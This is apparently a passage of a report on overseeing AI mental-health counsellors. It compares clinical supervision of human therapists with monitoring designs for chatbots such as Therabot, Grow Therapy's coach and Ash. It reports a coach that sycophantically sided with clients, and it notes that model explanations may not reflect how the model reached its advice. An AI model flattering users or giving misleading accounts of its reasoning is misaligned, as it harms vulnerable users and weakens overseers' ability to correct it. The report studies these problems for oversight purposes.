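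Protest could also mean that users have lost something that was helping them. A man who calmed himself every night with the same chatbot may sleep worse without it, and his complaint is then useful information about harm. A developer can't tell whether he is right from the number or anger of the complaints, but could find out by measuring everyone's alliance and symptoms, then giving the new model to a randomly chosen tenth of users first. If users with a strong alliance complain most and their symptoms worsen compared with those of similar users who still have the old model, the protest reflects a real loss. If their symptoms stay the same or improve, the developer has good reason to continue, with more help for people who find the change upsetting.

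A closure is harder because the company may lack the money and staff to help users through it. Woebot's maker shut its app in June 2025. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, users' reactions ranged from indifference to mourning. Such accounts show that some users grieve seriously, but not how many, because people who simply install another app seldom write about it. A retiring therapist can spend several sessions preparing a client and introduce them to a colleague. A company can do some of this by giving users several weeks' notice, a summary to take to a clinician and a person to contact about urgent problems.

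Closure also removes a means of oversight, because a former user who realises six months later that the advice harmed her may have nobody to complain to and no transcript to show. If the service is sold instead, the new owner may acquire intimate records and can change the model without having known its users. A loyal user base is part of what a buyer pays for, so the owner may hesitate to make a safety change that would drive users away. This last risk is an inference from the owner's incentives and would be difficult to observe from outside.

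### Alliance scores and revenue

The ratings that attached users give can also affect overseers who never meet them. *Therapy at your fingertips*, Reichman University's press release about the Kai trial, calls the formation of a therapeutic alliance one of the study's most striking findings and describes students' ratings of Kai as comparable to those of human therapists. The Washington Times repeated the claim about the bond alongside the suggestion that medical providers could use such systems to treat many patients cheaply. In the same article, Anat Shoshani, the study's lead author, called for insurers to cover services that combine AI and human therapy, provided that supervising therapists keep the AI from giving inappropriate advice.

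The ratings were close. Rastogi gives average warmth scores of 3.86 out of 5 for Kai and 3.74 for the therapists, and competence scores of 3.85 and 3.93. But the therapists were leading groups, so the comparison is between a private conversation and a shared one. The trial also gives a reason to distrust the ratings as a measure of quality. Only Kai did better than the waiting list on anxiety, but the ratings were about equal, so a buyer who saw only the ratings would have thought the two treatments equally good for anxiety.

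Companies don't always emphasise the alliance in their publicity. A press release on PR Newswire about Kai cites the trial's results for anxiety, depression, wellbeing and life satisfaction, and a badge from APA Labs, which considers scientific grounding when it evaluates mental health AI. These are better evidence than a bond score. But Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times that it wasn't clear whether the numerical improvement meant that people felt less depressed or anxious.

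In these examples, researchers and publicists present alliance scores as a strength, but none shows that a buyer or regulator has approved a harmful product because of them. Such an approval is plausible because a score described as "comparable to human therapists" is easy to understand, while a table of missed crises and worsening symptoms takes effort to produce and may embarrass the seller. An insurer that receives only alliance scores should ask for that table too.

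Revenue can have the same effect. If an app costs £10 a month, a user who recovers and leaves after three months brings in £30, while one who stays for a year because she can't cope without it brings in £120. Therapists who charge by the session have a similar conflict of interest, but a therapist with a waiting list can give the free hour to someone else. An app doesn't have a fixed number of hours to fill, so its maker loses income whenever a subscriber leaves.

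Continued use can help, because exercises only work if people practise them. In her interview with HCPLive, Shoshani called Kai's retention unusually high for the field, with 61% of users still active at week 12. She attributed this partly to Kai's memory of earlier conversations, which she said makes it feel like "returning to a space that already knows where you've been". That feeling could keep people practising long enough to recover, or keep them talking after they have stopped benefiting, and the retention rate would not distinguish between the two. A health service can reduce the conflict of interest by paying a fixed fee for each person treated rather than for each month of use.

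### How a bond can help people outside the conversation

A bond can also give outsiders information they would otherwise never receive. In the European survey that Balick describes, 47% of clients who used AI found it easier to open up to a chatbot than to a therapist, and only 13% found it harder. Reichman University reports that many of Kai's users found it easier to open up without fear of judgment or embarrassment. Neither result shows that a stronger bond produces more disclosure. People may feel safe because no human is listening, and some might say less if they knew a clinician could read the conversation.

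A disclosure can help only if the operator acts on it. Software scans Kai's conversations for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians review what it flags and can respond. When someone makes the same disclosure to a general-purpose chatbot, there may be no clinician to review it. In the European survey, 96% of respondents used general-purpose chatbots, so most of these extra disclosures probably never reached anyone who could help.

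Trust may also make people more willing to accept a referral. They might take a suggestion to see a doctor more seriously from a counsellor that has been useful for two months than from a banner with a telephone number. Shoshani calls Kai a "transitional bridge" that can help people reconnect with other people and with clinicians, and says that AI should direct higher-risk users to clinicians faster. This is a reasonable aim, but Kai users' interest in therapy fell, which suggests that a bond may not have that effect by default and that a user could just as easily prefer to keep talking to Kai.

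The two effects could work against each other, so an operator needs to look at every step between a user being at risk and getting help. In this invented example, 1,000 users of each version are at risk, and the software flags 90% of those who disclose their risk.

| | Warm version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the risk | 600 | 400 |
| Flagged by the software | 540 | 360 |
| Accept a referral | 270 (50%) | 216 (60%) |

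Users of the warm version are less willing to accept a referral, but more of them reach a human because more of them disclose the risk. If only 35% accepted, the number reaching a human would fall to 189 and the plain version would be safer. An operator that measured only disclosure, or only the acceptance rate, could choose the wrong version.

Attached users can also help expose faults. In April 2025, people who used ChatGPT every day quickly noticed that it had become more flattering and posted examples in public, which gave outsiders evidence to examine. Someone who knows a counsellor's usual manner may notice a bad update before the operator's tests detect it, but is less likely to notice a fault that was there from the beginning.

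### What a service can track

An operator can track most of these effects with a few questions and records. It should split each result by users' earlier alliance scores, because an overall average could hide a problem among the most attached users.

| Indicator | What to count | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to clinicians | Users now in treatment who have told their clinician | Including people who have no clinician |
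| Acceptance of referrals | People who attend a first appointment | Counting clicks on a link |
| Interest in human help | Users still unwell who would see a therapist | Including people who have recovered |
| Use after a restriction | Users who accept the limit, evade it or go elsewhere | Looking only at use of the app |
| Response to a model change | Complaints and symptoms, before and after | Treating every complaint as attachment |

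The acceptance rate for referrals depends on what the service counts as acceptance. Suppose it refers 200 people, 120 click on the link and 30 attend an appointment. The rate is 60% if it counts clicks and 15% if it counts attendance. The operator should also ask why the others didn't attend, because a six-month wait or a high fee could stop someone who wanted to go. If attendance is low only among users with a strong alliance, and they faced the same waits and fees as everyone else, attachment becomes a more likely explanation.

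Operators need to take the same care when interpreting use after a restriction. If an operator limits conversations to half an hour a day and total use falls by 40%, some people may have moved to a general-purpose chatbot, where the operator can't see them and no clinician reviews what they write, rather than accepted the limit. Two weeks later, the operator can use a short questionnaire to ask what people did with the time, whether they used another chatbot and whether they talked to anyone they know.

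## What clinical supervision does for human therapists and how well it works

A human therapist can also give harmful advice that a grateful client never questions. The profession's main safeguard is clinical supervision, in which a more experienced clinician regularly reviews the therapist's work. Therapists value supervision highly, and it probably makes them more skilled, but the evidence that it helps their clients is weak.

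### What happens in supervision

Suppose a trainee therapist, rather than a chatbot, had advised the woman with panic attacks to order her shopping online. The trainee tells her supervisor that the client is calmer, and the client's anxiety score has fallen. The supervisor asks how often the client leaves the house, and the trainee doesn't know. They rehearse how she might suggest a short trip to the supermarket without sounding impatient. She says she feels awful for having made things worse, and he tells her about a similar mistake of his own.

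That conversation helped to protect the client, developed the trainee's skill and gave her some support. O'Leary (2021), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Clinical Supervision and Client Outcomes*, gives the usual names for these functions: normative, formative and restorative. O'Leary notes that UK law does not require supervision, although the British Psychological Society considers it necessary for safe practice. Professional bodies give rather vague advice on how much supervision a therapist needs.

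NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018, last updated March 2024) applies to services that gave a course of treatment to more than 664,000 people in 2022–23. In these services, high-intensity therapists deliver full courses of psychological therapy, while psychological wellbeing practitioners offer briefer help for milder problems.

| Staff | Minimum supervision |
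|---|---|
| High-intensity therapist | 1 hour a week, individually |
| Trainee high-intensity therapist | The same, plus 1.5 hours on training cases during university days |
| Psychological wellbeing practitioner | 1 hour a week individually, plus 1 hour a fortnight in a group of up to 12 |

Part-time staff may have shorter meetings but not less frequent ones, so that problems are discussed promptly. The supervisor begins with clients' questionnaire scores and, over several weeks, reviews every current case, including those neither he nor the therapist would have chosen to discuss. He also watches or listens to some sessions, live or recorded, and may score them on a competence scale. This applies to qualified staff as well as trainees. Someone else is the therapist's line manager.

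An hour of supervision a week leaves little time for each client. The 37 Swedish therapists studied in *Does Practice Make Perfect?* (Lagerberg, Boswell and colleagues, 2024) held about 18 sessions a week on average, so an hour would allow just over three minutes for each session. If the therapist and supervisor discussed four clients a week for 15 minutes each, they would need more than a month to get through 18 clients. Looking at the scores first helps them notice a client who needs to be discussed sooner.

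### How trainees gain independence

A trainee in these NHS services starts by sitting in on experienced clinicians' sessions, and may run some sessions jointly with one of them. Her first cases should be fairly simple, and her caseload smaller than a qualified therapist's. Her supervisor assesses her competence and may share this assessment with her university. For wellbeing practitioners, Health Education England also specifies an assessment based on a recorded session with a real patient.

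After qualifying, the therapist has 12 months of extra support from an assigned colleague. NHS England requires at least one year of qualified practice before she supervises others, and recommends two. Her own weekly supervision continues throughout, so even as she becomes more independent and takes on harder cases alone, someone still reviews her work.

Supervisors often explain these stages with the integrated developmental model, in which a trainee moves from anxious dependence to confident practice in her own style while her supervisor gives her less structure. O'Leary calls the evidence for this model sparse. Lagerberg and colleagues cite a study of more than 150 therapists and 6,500 patients in which therapists became slightly less effective as they gained experience. A service therefore has better grounds for giving a trainee more independence if it has examined her sessions and her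 clients' progress than if it has only considered her time in the job.

### The trial of supervised and unsupervised therapists

The best-known experiment on supervision is a randomised trial by Bambling, King and colleagues (2006), reported in *Clinical supervision*. In the trial, 127 therapists gave 127 adults with major depression eight sessions of problem-solving treatment. Some therapists had no supervision, while the others had eight supervision sessions that focused either on specific skills for building an alliance or on what was happening between therapist and client.

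Clients of supervised therapists rated the alliance higher and finished with less severe depression than clients of unsupervised therapists. They also dropped out far less often (6.2% compared with 30.6%). The two kinds of supervision were equally effective for depression.

These results are impressive, but O'Leary points to several weaknesses. The trial was too small for some of its comparisons, and everyone involved knew which therapists had supervision, so therapists who believed in it may have tried harder once they got it. The supervised therapists also met their supervisor once before treatment began, and Bambling and colleagues did not separate the effect of this session from that of the later ones. Some of the benefit may have come from that first session rather than from the continuing review of cases. Both kinds of supervision focused on the alliance, so the trial provides little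 evidence about supervision that focuses on risk or technique.

### What reviews have found

*The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies and pooled 13 of them. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. Positive figures favour the supervision being tested.

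| Outcome | All comparisons | Against no supervision | Against another form of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists' competence | 0.47 (−0.14 to 1.07) | 0.95 (0.14 to 1.76) | 0.12 (−0.54 to 0.78) |
| Alliance with clients | 0.52 (−0.24 to 1.27) | 1.12 (0.21 to 2.03) | 0.05 (−0.76 to 0.85) |
| Clients' symptoms | 0.24 (0.00 to 0.48) | 0.28 (−0.07 to 0.62) | 0.11 (−0.33 to 0.54) |

The last two intervals for symptoms appear to be swapped in the paper, since neither is centred on its estimate. The table switches them back.

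Supervision clearly improved competence and alliance compared with no supervision, though only three or four comparisons support each result. The form of supervision made little difference, possibly because many comparisons were between similar methods, such as live feedback and feedback on a video. Schreyer and colleagues also suggest that supervision may stop adding much once it has certain basic features, which nobody has yet identified.

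The effect on symptoms is small and might be zero. If it is real, the average client in the supervised groups ended up better off than about 59% of clients in the comparison groups. Schreyer and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for all three outcomes, and judged only 3 of the 16 randomised trials to have a low risk of bias.

Better therapists should have healthier clients, so the gap between the first two rows and the third is surprising. One explanation is that the skills supervisors teach and measure matter less than supervisors assume. Schreyer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no relation between clients' outcomes and therapists' competence or adherence to the method, although a smaller meta-analysis found a weak link for competence. Another explanation is that some trials were poorly suited to detecting a benefit. In one, researchers randomly chose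 which clients the therapists would discuss in supervision, and those clients did no better than the rest. The therapists may have applied what they learned to all their clients.

Earlier reviews also found little evidence that supervision contributes substantially to clients' welfare. O'Leary reached this conclusion from 12 studies, and Simpson-Southward (2019), in *Clinical supervision of the treatment of depression*, found a moderate benefit for therapists but none for patients. Because the literature is so small, the reviews inevitably share some studies, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

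The evidence for supervision's supportive function comes mainly from what therapists report. O'Leary cites a survey in which UK therapists and trainees rated supervision as the most important influence on their practice. Schreyer and colleagues mention another in which therapists with regular supervision had fewer symptoms of exhaustion. Supervision plausibly protects them, but well-run clinics may provide both regular supervision and a bearable workload, and the workload could explain the difference.

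### Whether it matters who the supervisor is

If some supervisors were much better than others, their therapists' clients should recover more often. Tony Rousmaniere and colleagues looked for this effect in the records of 6,562 clients, 175 therapists and 23 supervisors at a Canadian mental health centre. According to O'Leary, differences between supervisors explained less than 0.04% of the variation in clients' outcomes.

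Whipple, Hoyt and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis in *Supervisor Variance in Psychotherapy Outcome in Routine Practice*, using records of 3,030 clients, 80 therapists and 39 supervisors at a US university counselling centre. The share was again below 1%, according to the entry of the same title in FORRT's database of replications. Rousmaniere worked on both studies, so the second is not fully independent. A much smaller study that O'Leary reviewed found a share of 16%, but with 9 supervisors and 76 clients this could easily have been chance.

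These studies can't show that supervision does nothing, because they compare supervisors with one another and not with an absence of supervision. If clients improved by 5 points when their therapists had no supervision and by 8 points with any supervisor in the clinic, supervision would add 3 points, yet differences between supervisors would explain none of the variation in improvement. The records would look the same if none of the supervisors helped. The Canadian clients also had fewer than five sessions on average, which left a good supervisor little time to affect their treatment.

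The finding suggests that a service gains little by searching for an exceptional supervisor. Seniority may not help either. In one of O'Leary's studies, clients improved slightly more when the supervisor had qualified more recently.

### What therapists leave out

Much supervision still depends on the therapist's account of her sessions, and therapists leave things out. In *Nature, Extent, and Importance of What Psychotherapy Trainees Do Not Disclose to Their Supervisors* (1996), Nicholas Ladany and colleagues found that nearly all the trainees they asked had kept something back. Some of it concerned their feelings about the supervisor, but trainees also hid clinical mistakes, which a supervisor needs to hear about.

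Honest therapists leave things out too, because they can't report what they haven't noticed. In Lambert's account, therapists foresaw only one of 40 deteriorations, and they had no reason to hide the other 39. A therapist's view of her clients may also affect her view of supervision. In *Effectiveness of cognitive behavioral therapy*, a study at a university training centre, trainees who thought their clients had improved more were also more satisfied with their supervision (r = 0.50). Because the trainees made both judgments, the correlation is poor evidence that the supervision worked.

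Results from using recordings in supervision are mixed, although recordings should solve much of this problem. One study in O'Leary's review compared the usual supervision of family therapists with supervision based on observing their sessions. Young people with serious behaviour problems improved more when their therapists' supervisors observed sessions. However, the observing supervisors were also more experienced, so observation may not explain all of the difference. Schreyer and colleagues describe a trial in which case discussions that included audio from sessions had almost no effect on patients' symptoms compared with no supervision. The researchers thought that listening to the recordings had left less time to discuss the cases.

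A recording shows what the therapist said, but someone has to choose which recording to play. A trainee who chooses may bring a session that went well or one that worries her. If she brings only sessions that worry her, her supervisor won't hear the ones in which she confidently made a mistake.

Clients' own reports can fill part of the gap. In another study that O'Leary reviewed, 28 trainees saw 100 clients, and some of the trainees discussed their clients' session-by-session feedback in supervision. Their clients improved more than the other trainees' clients, by a small to moderate amount. The paper omits details of the randomisation, and therapists who knew they were getting the feedback may have worked harder.

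### The alliance between therapist and supervisor

In 1983 Bordin applied his idea of the alliance to supervision. A good bond with a supervisor can make it easier to admit a mistake. O'Leary cites research in which trainees with a stronger supervisory alliance were more willing to disclose important information.

Yet a trainee who likes her supervisor may not want to disappoint him, and he may decide whether she passes. Shame about a mistake could have a similar effect. *The Supervisory Alliance* reviews a study that followed trainees through five supervision sessions. Those most prone to shame rated the alliance more favourably than the others did after the first session, but not after the fifth. Their early ratings may partly have reflected a wish to please, though the evidence is tentative because all the trainees came from one university.

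A comfortable supervisory relationship does not guarantee good outcomes for clients. In the study of client feedback, the supervisory alliance had little correlation with clients' outcomes. In another of O'Leary's studies, with 13 supervisors and 256 clients, clients did worse when the supervisor had a more agreeable personality. The researchers tested many correlations, so this one may be due to chance. But an agreeable supervisor could well hesitate to challenge a therapist who is doing badly.

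Masking can therefore occur at two levels. A client who is fond of her therapist may not say that the advice isn't working, and the therapist may hide her own doubts from a supervisor she likes or fears. Symptom scores and randomly chosen recordings help because they give the supervisor information that doesn't depend on either person's willingness to speak up.

### Evidence and custom

Outcome monitoring is the practice with the best evidence of benefit to clients, though most of that evidence concerns feedback to therapists, with or without a supervisor. Some evidence also supports having supervisors follow a defined method. In a study of 1,979 young people with serious antisocial behaviour, which O'Leary reviewed, those whose therapists' supervisors kept more closely to the protocol improved more. This correlation may exist because well-organised clinics also do other things better.

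The weekly hour of supervision is based largely on custom. O'Leary describes a study of 51 trainees in which the time spent discussing a client in supervision did not predict how that client fared. However, the study had serious flaws, and supervisors may spend longer on the clients who are hardest to help. Preferring senior supervisors, keeping the line manager separate and giving trainees independence in stages are all sensible, but these practices are based mostly on professional judgment.

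Supervision may still work as custom assumes, particularly in preventing rare disasters. Suppose it prevents one serious harm in every 1,000 clients. The studies that Schreyer and colleagues gathered include 2,282 patients. Even if half of them had therapists without supervision, we would expect only about one extra serious harm in that half, far too few to detect. Trials of this size therefore can't test whether supervision prevents rare disasters, which most people would consider the strongest reason for it. An AI counsellor with a million users could provide enough data, if its operator finds and counts the harms.

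## Designing supervision for a deployed AI counsellor

To protect clients and improve an AI counsellor's skill, an operator can have clinicians review its conversations and engineers change the system in response. The software doesn't need the support that therapists get from supervision, but clinicians who read about suicide and abuse all day do, so they should have their own supervision.

The main obstacle to supervising an AI counsellor is the number of conversations. A supervisor in NHS Talking Therapies can review a therapist's whole caseload within weeks, but a popular AI counsellor may hold more conversations in one night than a clinician could read in a year.

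### What carries over from human supervision

The supervisor of an AI counsellor can read complete transcripts instead of relying on a therapist's account of her sessions. To find out how often a client with panic attacks leaves the house, the supervisor can search two months of her messages. However, the transcripts omit anything the client never typed, and they don't show why the system gave its advice. A trainee therapist can explain why she suggested online shopping, but a model will give a plausible answer that may have little to do with how it arrived at the suggestion. Reviewers therefore have to test the model's explanation by changing the system and seeing whether its advice changes.

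An operator can correct an AI counsellor for every user at once, so a badly judged correction quickly affects everyone. Suppose reviewers find too many false alarms about suicide and raise the threshold for an alert. If 500 users a week are at risk and the share the software detects falls from 90% to 85%, it will miss 25 more of them every week. An operator should therefore test a correction on a small share of users first.

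Updating the underlying model is like replacing a therapist with a new one who has read the old one's notes. Users see the same name and may feel the same bond, but the new model can respond differently to the same message, so evidence about the old version doesn't automatically apply to it.

Of the practices used to supervise human counsellors, the weekly meeting works least well for an AI counsellor. It is suited to reviewing a pattern that develops over months, but a user who says at midnight that she has stored up tablets can't wait for the next meeting. An operator needs a separate, much faster process for escalation, which means passing a conversation or user to a human or a crisis service.

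### How existing services watch conversations

The Therabot trial came close to having a supervisor in every session. Clinicians and researchers reviewed the chatbot's replies and contacted participants to correct inappropriate ones, according to Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*. MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* reports that Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, monitored all the messages himself. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) report in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct a reply, for instance because it gave medical advice.

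About 100 people used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in all. Staff corrected about one reply for every 2,000 messages. The participants had already read those replies, so a correction could limit the harm but not prevent it.

Human review was slower in the Clare study. Schäfer and colleagues describe two researchers who read anonymised transcripts twice a week, looking for missed risks and inaccurate replies. No clinician watched in real time, and software handled any risk it detected. If the researchers read on Mondays and Thursdays, nobody would see a message from Thursday evening until Monday. Twice-weekly review can improve a system, but it comes too late for a crisis that the software misses. The study didn't measure how often the software missed a risk or raised a false alarm, so we don't know how many errors the researchers needed to catch.

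Staff in *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* followed a similar schedule, two or three times a week. That schedule is easier to defend for a quit-smoking service, where fewer conversations are likely to involve immediate danger.

The closest supervision was in general medicine. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, which asks patients about their symptoms before an appointment and suggests possible diagnoses. A physician watched each of 100 conversations live over a shared screen. Physicians were to interrupt if they saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the chat, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. They never had to interrupt, but they added a remark on three occasions, once to correct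 AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming. After every chat, the physician talked to the patient and could clear up errors.

Zero interruptions in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The result is also weak evidence about counselling, because the researchers excluded people whose main complaint concerned mental health. The study is more useful as a model of how to begin. The team paused recruitment after ten patients and resumed only after checking all the data and the supervision itself.

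Live supervision on this scale is expensive, and some services accept a short delay instead. Brodeur and colleagues mention Mo, a medical chatbot from the French company Alan, for which a physician must rate every reply within 15 minutes. Most mental health chatbots have much less supervision. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of purpose-built systems. Most reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot, and only two described a formal process for recording adverse events.

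### Grow Therapy's three layers

The most detailed account of supervision at scale comes from Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with more than 25,000 clinicians. Its AI coach supports clients between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company supervised 352,649 conversations with the coach over about ten months.

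The first layer operates before a client uses the coach. Psychologists wrote instructions that limit its role to reflection and practising skills. It may not diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide someone through trauma or handle a crisis, and it refers such matters to the client's therapist. The company then tests the coach on simulated clients. One asks for help with anxiety, then gradually reveals that he is taking more than his prescribed dose. Other tests check that the coach resists attempts to make it abandon its role, and that it doesn't treat ordinary distress as an emergency.

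The second layer works during the conversation. Each time a client writes, one model drafts the coach's reply while a separate model screens the message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms or violence at home. If the concern is mild, the system checks how the client is and offers resources. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. The therapist can also read the client's conversations or switch the coach off.

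In the third layer, another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and social workers then read a selection, giving priority to conversations that set off a safety alert and sampling poorly scored and unusually long ones more heavily. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations for comparison.

These reviewers found two faults that users might never have reported. The safety model was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis resources and interrupting their conversations needlessly, so the company adjusted the model's thresholds. Scult and colleagues say that in a later evaluation the model made fewer needless interruptions and detected real concerns at least as well as before.

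The coach also sycophantically agreed with clients' descriptions of partners and friends instead of helping them consider their own part in a conflict. In a mock conversation in the paper, a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder, and the coach calls the friendship draining and suggests keeping a distance, without asking about the friend's side. The scoring model rated that coach "Good" for empathy and "Unacceptable" for sycophancy, which is a reason to keep the two scores separate.

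The reviewers traced the sycophancy partly to the coach's memory. As a conversation grew, the coach had more of the client's own account to draw on and increasingly adopted her point of view. The company gave the model less of the earlier conversation, and the sycophancy scores improved. But a coach that remembers less is less able to notice that a client has given up supermarkets, then buses, then the office. An operator that shortens the counsellor's memory should ensure that whoever supervises it can still see the full history.

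The paper gives good evidence that reviewers can find faults and get them fixed, but much weaker evidence that clients are safer as a result. Three of its five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises the company and the fifth collaborates with it on research. They report no controlled comparison with another kind of supervision, and don't say how many conversations clinicians read or how quickly therapists responded to alerts. They report that clients' language became more hopeful in 61.9% of conversations, but a sycophantic coach might have the same effect.

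Clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations that the scoring model had flagged as in the others. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 conversations, and that 20% of the flagged ones and 5% of the others are poor. The flagged group then contains 20 poor conversations and the rest contains 45. Reading only the flagged group would save a lot of time but miss most of the poor conversations, so the random sample is essential.

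### Models as supervisors

Grow Therapy uses models to decide what humans read. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health*, propose a larger role for a model, as an automated supervisor for human trainees. Their system analyses a recorded session and calculates an urgency score from the client's risk (*R*), the severity of her symptoms (*S*) and the therapist's experience (*E*), each between 0 and 1:

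urgency = (0.40*R* + 0.35*S* + 0.25(1 − *E*)) × (1 + *v*)

Here *v* measures how sharply the client's mood shifts during the session. An urgency score above 0.7 alerts the supervisor immediately, one between 0.4 and 0.7 gives the session priority, and a score below 0.4 leads to routine feedback. If *R* is 0.5, *S* is 0.6 and *v* is 0, a therapist with an experience score of 0.9 gets an urgency score of about 0.44, and a beginner with 0.3 gets about 0.59. An operator could likewise treat every new version of an AI counsellor as a beginner, so that more of its conversations reach a human in the first weeks.

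The system is not ready for that job. It identified risk correctly in only 14 of 22 test sessions (63.6%), and with so few sessions the true figure could be anywhere from about 41% to more than 80%. The sessions were screening interviews by a virtual agent, and the researchers used pattern-matching rules instead of clinicians' judgments to determine the correct answers. They say their system cuts the delay in supervision from 72 hours to about ten seconds, but that is only the time the model takes to analyse a session. The client still has to wait for a person to read the alert and act on it.

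A model can be more useful in a narrower role. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with the chatbot Ash, whose live safety software screens for suicide and self-harm risks. A second model screened each conversation four times for the same risks. Clinicians then read the conversations that the second model had flagged but the live software had not.

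| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings, out of four, needed for a flag | 1 | 3 |
| Flagged by the second model | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, missed by the live software | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The live software missed 80 conversations with a confirmed risk, but Ash itself gave the user crisis resources in 77 of them. The two safeguards together therefore worked much better than the live software alone.

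Stamatis and colleagues raised the threshold in December because clinicians couldn't keep up with the flags. As a result, the share of conversations they reviewed that contained a real risk rose from 16% to 51%. The September data also support the change. All three failures were in conversations with at least three flags, and clinicians found none in the 318 conversations with only one or two. An operator that wants to save reviewers' time should likewise check what the change would have missed.

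Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing how the software had classified them. Six involved a risk, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. This suggests that Ash fails to provide crisis resources when there is a risk in fewer than about 0.5% of all conversations. The evidence about people at risk is much weaker, because six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. The audit covered only suicide and self-harm among users who had agreed to share their data. Four of its six authors work for Ash's maker.

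One of the three users who received no crisis resources left grateful feedback saying that the urge to self-harm had gone away. The conversation may well have helped, but a service that relied on feedback would have counted it as a success and had no reason to examine it.

### Reading every conversation or a selection

With in-the-loop review, a human checks each output before or soon after the user sees it. With on-the-loop review, humans watch overall quality, read flagged and sampled conversations, and change the system. Scult and colleagues argue that in-the-loop review can be less safe than it sounds, because people are bad at watching for rare events.

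The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. A clinician who reads hundreds of good replies in a row may similarly miss a bad one, and the problem gets worse as the counsellor improves. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* says that reviewers in clinical settings tend to trust AI output too much, and do worse under real work pressure.

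The comparison with Mackworth's observers is limited because they had only a moment to see each jump, while a clinician can reread a transcript and take breaks. Human checking also works well in some settings. *For the record*, a review of speech recognition in health care, cites a study in which checking cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But errors in those notes were common, so reviewers expected to find them. The review also warns that omissions are hard to spot, and many of an AI counsellor's worst faults are likely to be omissions, such as never asking whether a client has been back to the supermarket.

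The Therabot team found 13 faulty replies among thousands, so reading every reply can catch rare errors. Nobody has reported how many the team missed. An operator can measure how many faults its own reviewers miss by adding replies with known faults to their queue. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 in the first half-hour and 11 of 20 in the third hour, the shifts are too long.

Experts disagree about whether a human must always be involved. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman says a human must always be in the loop. The law professor Hank Greely would drop that requirement for any use in which developers prove that AI works at least as well without a human. Jacobson bases the amount of oversight on the evidence of safety and efficacy, and thinks no generative system is ready to treat diagnosed conditions independently.

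Jacobson's principle suggests having clinicians read every conversation while the service is small. If 100 users each hold three conversations a week, clinicians can read all 300 in about 50 hours. As the service grows, they can move to reading a selection, provided that the full reading has shown which faults occur and whether the software detects them. An operator that starts with a selection has no full reading to check its software against.

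### How many reviewers a service needs

Reading 100,000 conversations a week at ten minutes each would take clinicians about 16,700 hours. If each clinician can read attentively for 25 hours a week, the service would need about 667 clinicians. At an assumed £40 an hour, the reading would cost £6.67 per conversation, which would remove much of the reason for using software.

If they instead read only the 2,440 conversations that the safety software flagged in the earlier example, they would need about 407 hours, or 16 clinicians, and the cost would fall to about 16p per conversation across the whole service. About 332 of those hours would go on false alarms. If reviewers could dismiss each false alarm in two minutes, the total would fall to about 141 hours, but they might miss a real case.

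Ten minutes is enough for a short text chat, but a long or complicated conversation takes more.

The service would also need staff at night, which the weekly total doesn't show. The 2,440 flags average about 14.5 an hour around the clock, and reading them would take 145 minutes of staff time an hour. At least three people would have to be on duty at all times, which comes to 504 staffed hours a week instead of 407. The service would need more staff at busy times, and MedPath reports that people used Therabot most late at night and in moments of acute distress. A small company could share a night team with other services or contract with a crisis provider, as long as the night staff can see the conversation that set off the alert.

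### Oversight across a whole relationship

All the arrangements described so far mainly examine one conversation at a time. In *Alignment Plausibility*, Williams and colleagues want oversight to follow a user's conversations over weeks and months, as a supervisor follows a client's progress, to detect harms that develop slowly, such as dependency. They also want clear routes for escalation and for reporting even subtle harms.

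Under the proposal by Williams and colleagues, a developer would first write down the clinical values the system should follow, specifically enough to rule out, for example, reassurance that feeds a client's avoidance. The developer would then show how training instils those values and how oversight would detect departures from them. The researchers call a convincing case at all three levels "alignment plausibility", by analogy with biological plausibility, the credible account regulators expect of why a medical product should work.

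The developer of an AI counsellor has to argue that people can trust the system to behave well, because the alternatives don't fit counselling. The developer can't argue that the system is incapable of causing harm, since any system that can discuss suicide can discuss it badly. The developer also can't rely entirely on filters, because they miss harm that develops slowly.

Williams and colleagues see a risk in letting models judge other models throughout this process. A judging model trained on the same signals of user approval as the counsellor may share the counsellor's faults. If an operator uses one model to hold the conversations, watch for danger and score the results, the same tendency to treat agreement as good care could affect all three tasks. Regularly comparing the model's judgements with clinicians' ratings guards against this.

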